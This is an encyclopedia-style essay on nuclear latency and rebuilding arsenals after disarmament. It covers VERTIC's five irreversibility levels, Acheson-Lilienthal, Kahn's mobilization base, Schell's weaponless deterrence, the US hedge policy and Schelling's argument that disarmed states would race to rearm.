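# Rebuilding nuclear weapons after disarmament: latency, timelines and deterrence without weapons

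## What a disarmed state would still have

A state that dismantles its last nuclear warhead keeps many of the scientists, machinists and factories that built its weapons, along with aircraft, missiles and usually a stock of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them, measured by how many it could make and how soon. Reconstitution is rebuilding an arsenal after giving it up. Only South Africa has built nuclear weapons and then renounced all of them, so most of the writing on reconstitution concerns a hypothetical world in which the United States, Russia, China and the other nuclear powers have done the same.

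In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) recalled asking in a 1976 article what it means to "have the bomb". India had exploded a nuclear device two years before the article appeared, but said it was interested only in peaceful explosions. Schelling argued that people who asked whether India had the bomb meant whether it had the experts, laboratories and equipment to produce one if it decided to. They did not mean, and perhaps did not care, whether it had a finished weapon in storage. He compared India to Switzerland, which he said did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Most Swiss soldiers are civilians on an ordinary day, but they are trained and assigned to units, so a neighbour planning an invasion should count them too.

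Schelling concluded that the useful answer to how fast a government could rearm is a schedule of how many weapons, and of what yield, it could field by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India, which has already produced weapons, might need a few weeks or less to rebuild after disarming, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

Rebuild time is the interval between the decision to rearm and the first usable weapon or an arsenal of a stated size. An estimate of it means little unless it specifies the number of weapons. One disarmed state might assemble three bombs in a month from hidden plutonium and then make no more for four years, while another might need two years to make its first weapon but produce fifty in the third. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear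 Disarmament*, count a state as rearmed once it has made ten or more weapons. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that ten weapons could matter a great deal in a world where nobody else had any.

The related term "breakout" causes some confusion because it is used in two ways. In writing on disarmament, it means leaving or violating an agreement in order to make weapons. In the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, "breakout time" means only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, excluding the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon and fit it to a delivery system. A state could therefore have a short breakout time in the Iranian sense but a much longer rebuild time in Schelling's sense.

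### What outlasts the warheads

An advanced industrial country has most of what a weapons programme needs, whether or not it has ever wanted a bomb. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists these needs as enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a very large construction project, and somewhere to test. Disarmament measures can apply to fewer things: the fissile material, the warhead plants and laboratories, the skilled people and the delivery vehicles.

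Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London verification centre VERTIC, describes acquiring this material as the hardest part of making a bomb. Dismantling a warhead does not destroy it. The US Department of Energy defines dismantlement as complete once technicians have separated the high explosives from the fissile components. The pit, the plutonium or uranium core that the explosives would have compressed, then usually goes into storage and remains usable in another warhead.

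Highly enriched uranium is easier to make unusable in weapons than plutonium. Technicians can blend it with natural or depleted uranium until it is useful only as reactor fuel, and a state would have to enrich it again to use it in weapons. Blending does not work as well for plutonium, because nearly every mixture of its isotopes can be used in a weapon and chemists can separate it again from uranium. The experience of the United States and Russia reflects this difference. A 1993 agreement provided for the conversion of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel. A 2000 agreement for each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium broke down while the two governments still disagreed over the method. A disarmed state may also have undeclared material. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

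The warhead plants shape the material into pits and assemble the pits with their explosives and electronics. How much a state loses by demolishing one of these plants depends on what it has stored. A state with hundreds of intact pits hardly needs a pit factory. If it has plenty of plutonium but no pits, it needs the factory to make a bomb, and enrichment plants matter little until the existing stock runs out. Cliff and colleagues judge that an assembly plant would be easier to rebuild and less conspicuous than a plant for producing fissile material.

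The staff of those plants have both explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses the definitions of the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in which explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and passed on in documents or computer files, while tacit knowledge has not been written down in that way and perhaps could not be. People gain tacit knowledge by practice. A machinist, for example, needs it to shape weapon components to the required quality, even when a computer guides the tool. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb, underrated it. An article in The Independent recounts that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy; the laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering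 problems that the physicists had not foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, infer that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented". Mayhew and colleagues accept that the expertise would fade, but they point out that the essential ideas are decades old and that a determined state could recover them, though more slowly and perhaps with a cruder design.

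A disarmed state would still have its weapons experts, and they would need work. After South Africa closed its weapons programme, sixteen of its former experts threatened to sell what they knew. They later admitted that they had been bluffing in the hope of a better retirement package.

Delivery vehicles are the part of an arsenal that a disarmed state would be most likely to keep openly. Almost every modern missile or aircraft that can carry a nuclear weapon can also carry a conventional one, and no military will scrap its air force for the sake of a disarmament treaty. The physicist Steve Fetter, whom Cliff and colleagues cite, put the cost of delivery vehicles at up to ten times that of the warheads they carry. He added that a state in need could use civilian aircraft or ships instead. Even after the United States converted bombers to conventional use under START I, the 1991 US–Soviet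 treaty on strategic arms, Russia continued to worry that they could be returned to their nuclear role. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that disarmament measures may work better if they focus on the weapons and leave delivery vehicles aside.

### VERTIC's five end states

If so much survives, disarmament cannot be "irreversible" in the dictionary sense. Cliff and colleagues accept this and treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. They suggest that "unarmed" would describe such countries better than "disarmed". Using this definition, they describe five end states, each adding a step to the one before.

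| Level | What the state does | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| One | Dismantles all warheads and stops making fissile material for weapons | Intact pits, fissile stocks and all its plants |
| Two | Also destroys the pits | Fissile material in other forms, and the means to make more |
| Three | Also destroys its highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and accepts monitoring of all nuclear facilities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants under inspection |
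| Four | Also eliminates enrichment and reprocessing | Reactors that run on fuel from elsewhere |
| Five | Also eliminates every other nuclear facility, reactors included | People, documents and general industry |

The two routes to bomb material are enrichment, which raises the share of the fissile isotope in uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Level Three monitoring is the kind that states without nuclear weapons already accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material.

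Cliff and colleagues apply the ladder to a fictional nuclear power, Country A, which has 129 warheads and separate enrichment plants for its military and its electricity industry. At Level One, all the warheads have been dismantled and the military plant has either stopped or switched to civil work. The civil plant runs as before. Country A could switch it to making weapons uranium fairly soon, because the process that makes reactor fuel also makes bomb material if run for longer. The country doesn't lose the means to make its own fissile material until Level Four, by which point its power reactor must get fuel from a foreign or multilateral supplier.

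One country could adopt that arrangement, but it would be harder for every country to reach Level Four, because somebody has to enrich the fuel. Mayhew and colleagues even say that eliminating all enrichment plants would end nuclear power, and they expect developing countries in particular to resist. One solution would be an enrichment plant under international control, though it would have to be on some country's territory.

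Cliff and colleagues regard fissile material as the main obstacle to a bomb, so they base their levels on it and deliberately leave out warhead plants and delivery vehicles. A state could reach Level Four and still have a warhead assembly hall and bombers. Cliff and colleagues recognise this, and note that a state would make rearmament harder still if it demolished its pit factory while destroying its pits. Mayhew and colleagues build on the VERTIC levels with a sequence of nine steps that covers some of what the levels omit. The sequence starts at an earlier stage, with the removal of warheads from missiles and aircraft, and includes destroying pit factories and ending investment in weapons laboratories. They rate the removal of warheads as a limited obstacle to rearmament, the destruction of pits as a moderate one and the destruction of pit factories as a significant one. Their last step,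 ending all enrichment of uranium for weapons and all reprocessing, corresponds roughly to Level Four, and they do not ask states to close their power reactors.

The main proposals for a world without ready weapons can be placed roughly on the ladder. A virtual arsenal is a set of nuclear weapons kept in parts, or a maintained capacity to make them, with none ready for use. The version that keeps the parts sits below Level One. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on the idea, pictured warheads stored away from their missiles, so that a state could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. The version that keeps only the capacity belongs at Level One or Two, where no warhead exists but the plants, trained staff and fissile stocks remain. Jonathan Schell's "weaponless deterrence", in which the ability to rebuild is itself meant to deter rearmament and attack, is an example. Full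 dismantlement means Level Four or Five. A state has some latency at every level, though less at the higher ones, so latency has no level of its own.

### Capacity by policy and capacity by default

Two states with the same capacity to rebuild may have acquired it with different intentions. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) distinguishes a capacity that a government deliberately maintains to deter others and hedge against future threats ("Tier One") from one that comes incidentally with a civil nuclear industry ("Tier Two"). Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, could cite his own government as an example of Tier One. In its 2010 nuclear policy review, the Obama administration planned to restore the country's weapons plants so that the United States could keep fewer warheads in reserve. According to Cliff and colleagues,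 the review also called for modern facilities and a skilled workforce even in a completely disarmed world.

The incidental kind is much more common. Ford cites estimates from Mazarr's 1997 volume that perhaps forty countries were technically capable of building nuclear weapons and that twenty-two possessed or controlled separated plutonium. The figures are old, and "technically capable" can mean anywhere from a few months' work to a decade's. Still, they show that many governments have some sort of schedule, in Schelling's sense, without having drawn one up.

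An abolition treaty could eliminate most of the deliberate capacity by forbidding weapons laboratories, stored pits and rearmament drills. It could not reduce the incidental capacity without interfering with the electricity supply, as Levels Four and Five do. Inspectors at a centrifuge plant can measure how far the operators have enriched the uranium, but they cannot determine what the government would do with the plant in a war.

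Writers on disarmament disagree about what states should do with the capacity that remains. Schell and those who follow him would keep the ability to rebuild, so that any state tempted to cheat would expect others to match its new arsenal before it could benefit. Schelling thought it safer to keep some weapons, because he expected disarmed states that were all prepared to rebuild to race for the first few weapons in any serious crisis. Others would dismantle the capacity along with the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes this task as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions.

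## The case for deterring with the ability to rebuild

A treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need a way to deal with a government that signs it and later builds a bomb. Inspectors could report the violation, but someone would then have to make the violator stop, and a great power could defeat any force the United Nations is likely to command. Supporters of keeping the ability to rebuild argue that the threatened states can deal with the violator themselves by rearming soon after it does.

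The people who developed this argument disagreed about most other things. Herman Kahn planned for nuclear war and Jonathan Schell wanted to make it impossible, but both thought that the ability to build nuclear weapons could provide some of the deterrence that the weapons themselves provide.

### Plants in every great power

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how governments might control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal advised the committee, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

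The Authority would have had sole charge of everything the board considered intrinsically dangerous: uranium and other raw materials, the plants that make fissile material, and research on atomic explosives. Governments and private companies could do the rest, such as medical and scientific work with small reactors. But the dangerous plants had to stand on some country's territory. The board did not believe the Authority could defend them against that country's army, and wrote that a United Nations guard "could be little more than a token".

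The board proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among the major powers. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would know that its rivals had similar ones on theirs and could seize them in turn. The board wanted the Authority's charter to include a systematic plan for where everything went, so that a "strategic balance" would survive even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed. The reactors that made fissile material would also generate electricity, so many countries would want one, but security, rather than economics, would determine which countries got them. A chosen country could pick the site that best suited its industry. The board suggested competitive bidding for the safer power plants, which did not affect the balance.

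Spreading the plants would also have given other countries less reason to cheat. In 1946 the major production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, were all in the United States. A country that feared the Americans could either trust their intentions or start a secret programme of its own. The board thought such countries would feel safer with dangerous plants inside their own borders.

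The plan also protected other countries by giving them time to prepare. The board estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, and the seizure itself would be an unmistakable sign of hostile intent. To keep the interval long, the board wanted small stockpiles and plants that were hard to convert to weapons work. It also wanted material "denatured" so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it, a hope that was largely mistaken for plutonium.

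The United States presented a version of the scheme to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, but it failed there. No international authority ever distributed the plants, so it is unknown whether a host government would have left them alone. The board also assumed that a country with a plant could turn its output into weapons about as fast as its rivals could. In 1946 only the United States and its wartime partners had people who had done this. The board recognised that the skill came from practice, and expected other countries to develop their own skilled groups over several years.

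### Kahn's mobilization base

After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the two superpowers built arsenals so large that few people thought about deterring with factories alone. Strategists still asked what spare productive capacity was worth. Kahn, who was known for his calculations about surviving nuclear war, called this capacity a mobilization base, meaning the plants, designs and trained people that let a country expand its forces quickly. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Ford quotes, he suggested that such a base might be especially valuable when an arms control agreement was in force.

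Kahn explained why in a 1984 book. Every agreement leaves some room for cheating. A country that cannot react quickly must either refuse an imperfect agreement or sign it and hope that the other side complies. If it can expand production as soon as it finds a violation, it can accept the risk of signing, because the cheat will gain only a short lead and then face an accelerated arms race. Kahn thought that Soviet leaders considering a violation would find this penalty "very credible".

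There is good reason to agree with him on that point. A government that carries out a threat of nuclear retaliation against another nuclear power could lose its own cities, so its enemy may doubt that it would act. Restarting a production line costs money, and a threatened country would want the weapons anyway. A threat to rearm if an enemy does is therefore about as believable as a threat can be, so long as the country has kept the means to do it.

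Kahn, however, proposed the mobilization base for a world in which both superpowers kept large arsenals. A Soviet government that secretly built extra missiles would still have faced the existing American ones when it revealed them. He rejected total disarmament. In *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, Kahn (1984) argued that hidden weapons or bomb material would give whoever had them an extraordinary advantage over everyone who had disarmed honestly.

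Two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, took the argument further in a 1990 paper, proposing that the Pentagon treat the demonstrated ability to produce a weapon as "a product in its own right". Engineers would develop a system to within a chosen time of deployment and hold it there. The government could vary that interval as threats grew or receded. Rivals who knew of the work would see little point in a build-up that the United States could match, and the United States could keep smaller standing forces. Gold and Wagner, like Kahn, meant the potential weapons to supplement real ones.

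### Schell's argument

Schell, a staff writer on *The New Yorker*, had described the consequences of nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) and left others to find the political remedy. In *The Abolition* (1984) he tried to find one himself. He thought earlier disarmament plans had stalled because they appeared to need a world government, which hardly any country wanted. He looked for a way to abolish nuclear weapons while relying on the deterrence governments already practised.

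His argument, which Ford quotes at length, can be set out in steps:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, so every capable state could return to making them after abolition.
2. If one state broke the agreement and began to build an arsenal, the states it threatened would build arsenals too.
3. Once they had done so, the violator could not use its weapons without suffering retaliation, and would be in the same position as a nuclear power in the Cold War.
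4. Governments would know all this before deciding whether to break the agreement.

He concluded that a state would gain nothing from breakout, and that deterrence would therefore continue after the last warhead was gone. He wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation."

Schell thought that abolition was possible because people would still know how to build nuclear weapons, the same knowledge that others regarded as the great obstacle to it. If that knowledge could be forgotten, a state that rediscovered it might have a monopoly for years. Because everyone remembers, no monopoly can last. In a later interview published by History News Network, he still called this knowledge, the "bomb in the mind", the foundation of the whole nuclear dilemma.

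Knowing how to build nuclear weapons deters much less than having factories ready to build them, though. A government with only physics textbooks and an electricity industry might take years to answer a violation, by which time the violator could have won a war. Schell recognized this, so his agreement would have allowed "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms" and held each major power to a defined state of readiness. The treaty would have forbidden going beyond those preparations, much as existing arms treaties forbid going beyond a certain number of missiles.

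A police force able to compel Russia or the United States to disarm would have to be stronger than either, and whoever commanded it would in effect be a world government. Schell's agreement needs no such force, because each threatened state would rearm out of fear, and the violator's knowledge of this protects the agreement. The New York Review of Books quoted him as expecting each nation to see that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage".

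Schell accepted that such an agreement would leave the world's political quarrels where they were. He wanted to "freeze the status quo" while removing the danger of a nuclear holocaust. The magazine's reviewer, a former chief scientific adviser on defence in Britain, complained that Schell did not say whose status quo this was or who would preserve it. The complaint is fair, because a government that wants to change a border has less to gain from a frozen world than one that is content with its borders, and Schell's agreement depends on both preferring it to a return of the arms race.

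Some of Schell's allies in the peace movement disliked the plan for a different reason. In a review also titled *The Abolition*, McFarlane (1984) objected that Schell had based abolition on continued deterrence and had taken a route that military planners might accept. Schell would probably have accepted that description, since his agreement keeps the principle of deterrence while reducing its immediate terror. He thought the threat to destroy cities was always wrong, but he also thought governments would give up their weapons only if they could keep some of the protection the weapons gave them.

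Twenty-five years later, Schell gave rather less weight to preparations for rebuilding. In *The Power of Abolition*, his contribution to a debate about a study by George Perkovich and James Acton, he imagined all the major powers putting political, economic and even military pressure on a few small holdouts. He did not think this would work against a great power. If Russia broke an abolition agreement, he argued, the United States could try to stop it only by returning to nuclear arms itself. Weaponless deterrence therefore remained the last resort in the hardest case. But he now wanted states to keep taking steps "below zero" after the last warhead was gone, ending with a legal ban that made possession a crime against humanity, though he still held that they could never completely erase their latent capacity.

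### How long a cheat would be ahead

Schell's second step needs the other states to rearm in time, and simple arithmetic helps to show what "in time" requires. Suppose that the violator needs *v* months to build an arsenal of a given size, that the other states discover the violation after *d* months, and that they then need *r* months to build an arsenal of the same size. The violator is ahead for

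*d* + *r* − *v* months.

If every state needs six months to rebuild and the others notice a violation after two, the violator has a nuclear monopoly for two months. The monopoly would also last two months if every state needed two years. For equally prepared states, its length depends on how fast the others notice and hardly at all on how fast anyone builds. The strongest argument for allowing regulated preparations is that they would stop a state from getting far ahead by preparing alone. If the violator had secretly cut its rebuild time to three months while its rivals still needed six, its monopoly would last five months instead of two.

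A violator with a hidden stock of finished warheads has nothing left to build, so *v* is zero. If it announces the weapons itself, *d* is also zero, and it is ahead for as long as others take to rearm. Short rebuild times are therefore much safer than long ones against this kind of cheating, which is the kind that worried Kahn.

Any state could turn out to be a violator or a victim, so treaty rules that let victims rearm in a week would let a violator do the same. Lilienthal's board preferred a long rearmament time, so that a seizure of nuclear facilities would give a year's warning, while people more worried about hidden warheads preferred a short one. Thomas Schelling and Kenneth Waltz argued that states able to rearm quickly would race to do so in a crisis, but Michael Mazarr and Bruce Blair disputed this.

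Missile defences would also affect this kind of deterrence. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, points out that defences would give the threatened states more time, since the violator could not easily use its first few weapons against them. If the violator had defences, they would protect it from the response. One writer he discusses proposed that the states enforcing the treaty combine their missile forces so that they could overwhelm any one violator's defences. An abolition agreement would then have to govern interceptors and conventional missiles as well as bomb factories.

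### Months, weeks or days

After the Cold War, several American analysts turned Schell's general idea into more specific proposals. The proposals differ in what states would keep, who would monitor it and how soon they could rebuild their weapons.

| Design | What states would keep | Who would hold or watch it | How soon weapons return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | Production plants and small stocks of material | An international authority | A year or more, for numbers that matter in war |
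| Schell, 1984 | Knowledge and permitted preparations for manufacture | Governments, within limits set by the agreement | After an interval that the agreement defines |
| Molander and Wilson, 1993 | A small number of weapons and the capacity to make many more | Governments, under intrusive international inspection | Hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Warheads, missiles, guidance sets and fissile material, stored as components | Governments | A few dozen within days or weeks |

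Roger Molander and Peter Wilson worked on their version at the RAND Corporation, in a study for the US Air Force with Marc Dean Millot. They called it "virtual abolition", which is a little misleading because the nuclear powers would have kept a few weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their own territory. The capacity to rebuild would have protected them against a rival that broke the agreement on a large scale. A state with a secret cache of ten bombs would never have had a monopoly, so the plan avoids Kahn's objection to total disarmament, but only because the nuclear powers would not have disarmed completely.

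To produce a thousand weapons within months, a country needs large stocks of pits or fissile material, assembly lines, trained crews and enough working delivery vehicles. A country that kept all this would have given up most of its warheads but hardly any of its weapons industry. Inspectors would have to distinguish a complex that was ready to make a thousand weapons from one that had secretly started making them.

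Mazarr's virtual arsenals would return sooner and in smaller numbers. He wanted governments to remove every nuclear weapon from day-to-day service. He hoped this would make the weapons marginal to world politics, while the threat to reassemble them would still perform their core missions. The short reassembly time suits a world in which somebody may have hidden warheads, but it also leaves a state very close to having an arsenal. James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said of India and Pakistan in 1993 that the difference between assembled weapons and weapons that could be assembled within a few days was "a very small distinction". Many supporters of abolition would say the same about Mazarr's design and would regard it as a stage in disarmament at most.

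Other writers have considered relying on latency with no weapons left. In a 2009 report for Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, Garry George endorsed deterrence "fully based on latency". A 2010 conference paper by Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two physical scientists with long experience of nuclear policy, examined deterrence in a world without nuclear weapons. Ford describes their view of reconstitution as not unfavourable. Although they were among the more sympathetic experts on the question, they wrote that it was not yet clear whether a world with no nuclear weapons was consistent with strategic stability.

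Each of the four designs in the table addresses a different concern, and together they do not form a steady progression towards or away from readiness. Lilienthal's board feared a sudden national seizure, Molander and Wilson feared a rival's large-scale breakout, and Mazarr hoped to remove the weapons from everyday politics without asking governments to give up their protection. A treaty drafted to address one of these concerns could easily make another worse.

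### The American hedge

The United States has practised a partial version of the idea since the early 1990s, while keeping a large arsenal. Under START I it reduced its operational forces and kept many of the withdrawn warheads in reserve. The RAND analysts wrote in 1993 that something like a one-sided virtual abolition might already be under way.

The Clinton administration made the policy explicit in its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, which called it "lead and hedge". The United States would lead by reducing its deployed weapons and hedge by storing warheads and keeping enough missiles and bombers to carry them. If relations with Russia deteriorated, crews could load the warheads again. Secretary of Defense William Perry presented this as a balance between American leadership and insurance against an uncertain future.

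The administration of George W. Bush kept the reserve but tried to rely less on stored warheads and more on the factories that could make new ones. In 2007 Ford, then an official in the administration, told a conference in Nagasaki that the United States was dismantling warheads faster but could not yet dismantle every one it withdrew, because it might need them if world politics changed suddenly or one type of weapon developed a fault. He also suggested that the ability to rebuild might have to help deter breakout from a world without nuclear weapons, which surprised some disarmament campaigners. In a joint paper in 2008, the Departments of Defense and Energy said the reserve could shrink as the weapons complex became "responsive", meaning able to design and make new warheads when the government needed them. The Obama administration adopted much the same plan in its 2010 review.

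In the 1990s the United States exchanged deployed warheads for stored ones on a large scale. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that without that reserve the country would have reduced its deployed forces much more slowly and might have stopped much sooner. No one can test this claim, but the officials responsible gave the same reason at the time.

The plan to rely on factories instead of stored warheads went less well. The 2008 paper warned that the country would need its reserve until a responsive complex was operating. Sixteen years later, according to Ford, the complex was only large enough to maintain the existing arsenal, not to make significant numbers of additional weapons. He credited the previous two administrations with starting to reverse its decline, and described the work as difficult, slow and expensive.

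Ford fears that this weakness has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals, because they know the United States would struggle to compete. If so, the loss of productive capacity has had the effect Kahn would have predicted. But Ford offers no evidence from Russian or Chinese decisions, and both governments may have had other reasons to build.

The reserve has mattered more since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in early 2026. The United States could exceed the old limits fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. It could not soon add many newly made warheads if its weapons complex is still as limited as Ford found it in 2024. The existing hedge is mostly real weapons in storage, which is closer to Mazarr's design than to Schell's.

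American experience therefore supports Kahn better than it supports Schell. It gives good reason to think that a government will reduce its deployed forces when it can reverse the reduction. But the United States had thousands of warheads throughout, and a Russian leader who cheated would have faced them immediately. Ford doubts that deterrence without weapons could keep a disarmed world stable, but he still thinks the capacity to produce weapons is worth having because it can let nuclear powers reduce their reserves.

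### Signing what can be undone

There is also a political argument for reversibility, which would matter even if the strategic theory were weak. Governments acquire nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, and when they sign an abolition treaty they cannot know whether a comparable threat will return. A reversible treaty lets a government that misjudges the future correct its mistake. Under an irreversible one the mistake may be fatal, so a cautious government will refuse to sign. Ford writes that giving up the option of rearming while existential threats remain possible "would seem a sort of madness". He thinks that campaigners who insist on irreversibility may discourage the nuclear powers from considering disarmament seriously.

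The Non-Proliferation Treaty already makes some allowance for this. It lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* offered the American government similar reassurance in 1946. Its chapter on the transition to international control pointed out that the United States would have plants on its own soil at every stage, and that if the plan collapsed halfway, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

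That sentence can't have reassured Moscow as it did Washington. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs, their plants and the only people who knew how to use them. The ability to rebuild helps persuade states to sign a treaty only if they have it in roughly equal measure, because a state that would be slower to rebuild has a reason to refuse.

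The best evidence that the ability to rebuild can win support for disarmament comes from nuclear testing. Ritchie's study of irreversibility finds that the United States' acceptance of an end to its tests rested on conditional reversibility, meaning that the government agreed to stop on condition that it could start again. The weapons laboratories had long argued that they needed explosions to be sure that the warheads worked. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, subject to several safeguards. The government would fund a large scientific programme to maintain the warheads without testing, keep modern laboratories that could attract good scientists, and preserve a basic ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the country. Clinton added that he would be prepared, in consultation with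 Congress, to withdraw from the treaty if his advisers could no longer certify a type of weapon essential to the deterrent.

These promises gave the people with the most to lose a reason to cooperate. The laboratories received new work and machines, and military leaders received a way out of the treaty. The case resembles Schell's idea in one respect, because the government gave up testing but deliberately kept the means to resume it. This did not overcome all the opposition. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, although the testing moratorium that began in 1992 continued.

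Giving up tests is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up weapons. The United States had already conducted more than a thousand tests, and its warheads remained in service. The safeguards also had a drawback for anyone who hoped the ban would lead to disarmament, because they maintained the laboratories, experts and test site that an abolition treaty would later have to address.

The countries that have given up nuclear weapons or programmes offer less support for the political argument. Ford notes that Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry as both returned to democracy, and that South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid ended and the Communist threat its leaders had feared receded. In those cases the danger diminished before the countries gave up their weapons or programmes. Some experts infer that abolition will become possible only after a similar change among the great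 powers, by which time the ability to rebuild may not matter much. Schell's supporters reply that this gets the order wrong. They want to keep the ability to rebuild so that states can disarm while they are still rivals.

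## The case that disarmed states would race to rearm

Schell and his critics both expect governments to keep looking after their own security once the weapons are gone. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, points out that virtual abolition appeals to the same self-help arguments that people normally use against disarmament. The critics think these arguments still count against virtual abolition, because in a serious crisis each disarmed government would expect the others to rearm and would try to finish before them.

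In 2007 four former American officials, Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz, called for a world without nuclear weapons, and abolition became a respectable subject among nuclear policy specialists. Two years later Schelling complained that hardly anyone in this new movement had asked why such a world should be safer than one with some nuclear weapons. He thought a disarmed world deserved as much scrutiny as strategists had given, over half a century, to whether armed rivals could deter each other safely.

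### Any war could become a nuclear war

Schelling had been interested in the question since 1962, when he published "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought deterrence would still matter after total disarmament. "Short of universal brain surgery", he wrote, nothing could make people forget weapons or how to build them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz quoted the line with approval nearly fifty years later, in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*.

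Schelling still held this view in 2009, but the proposals he was criticising had changed. In 1962 diplomats were discussing "general and complete disarmament", which covered armies as well as nuclear weapons. Kissinger and his colleagues proposed to abolish only nuclear weapons, so large conventional wars would remain possible.

Nuclear deterrence also had a much better record by 2009. The 1962 essay appeared six months before the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was still learning how to protect its bombers and missiles against surprise attack. By 2009, nuclear weapons had not been used in war for more than 63 years. Schelling counted about eight wars in which one side had them and did not use them. He credited a taboo against their use as well as mutual deterrence, and said that strategists in the first two decades after 1945 would not have believed such restraint possible.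 A disarmed world therefore had to improve on an arrangement that seemed to be preventing nuclear war.

His 2009 argument starts with a major war, or a crisis that seems likely to lead to one. No country had nuclear weapons when the great powers went to war in 1939, but before the war ended, the United States had invented the bomb, built it and used it on two cities. A government at war after abolition would find it easier to build the bomb because it has already been invented.

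Each government would then have to guess what its enemies were doing. Schelling argues that even "responsible" governments would make sure they could get fissile material in an emergency, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same. A government that waited for proof that its enemy was rearming might find out too late. All of them would therefore start early, secretly or openly, and each would see its fears confirmed by what the others did.

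The first government to complete a few weapons would have an advantage until its enemy caught up. Schelling thought it might bomb the enemy's weapons plants and demand surrender while it went on building its own arsenal. Or it might threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stopped rearming and let inspectors or saboteurs search for its laboratories and hidden material. It might even try to kill the enemy's leaders at the outset. Whichever it chose, it would believe it was acting in self-defence. He also imagined a hurried "rearmament agreement", under which the rivals would build small arsenals, watched by the inspectors who had policed disarmament, but he said only that this "might, just might" be proposed.

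Crisis stability means that no side gains by striking or arming first as tension rises. The nuclear powers have achieved much of this stability with submarines and dispersed missiles, because an attacker cannot expect to destroy enough of them to escape retaliation. In a disarmed world, the first state to rearm would face an enemy with no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world" in which governments prepared for that possibility in peacetime. He expected them to practise rebuilding their weapons, choose targets among their rivals' nuclear facilities and make finding those facilities the highest priority of their intelligence services.

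He was more confident in this conclusion than his essay justifies. He said he had seen no analysis of how wars and crises would unfold after disarmament, and he hoped the answers would be favourable. Yet he stated flatly that the urge to pre-empt would dominate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published a reply that questions how much the winner of the race would gain, since a few nuclear weapons are of little use for defeating an army.

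Schelling's argument applies to any disarmed world in which a country could make a bomb before a war ended, whether or not states deliberately kept the capacity to rebuild. He asked whether reducing that capacity would help and left the question open.

### Stopping a rival before it catches up

A state might also attack in peacetime. In *On Thermonuclear War*, as Ford quotes it, Kahn imagined a disarmament agreement breaking down after one side had cheated or rearmed faster. The leading side would know that its rival would eventually catch up and that both would then live under a balance of terror. It might feel obliged to "perform a great public service by arranging a stop to the arms race", most reliably by destroying its opponent.

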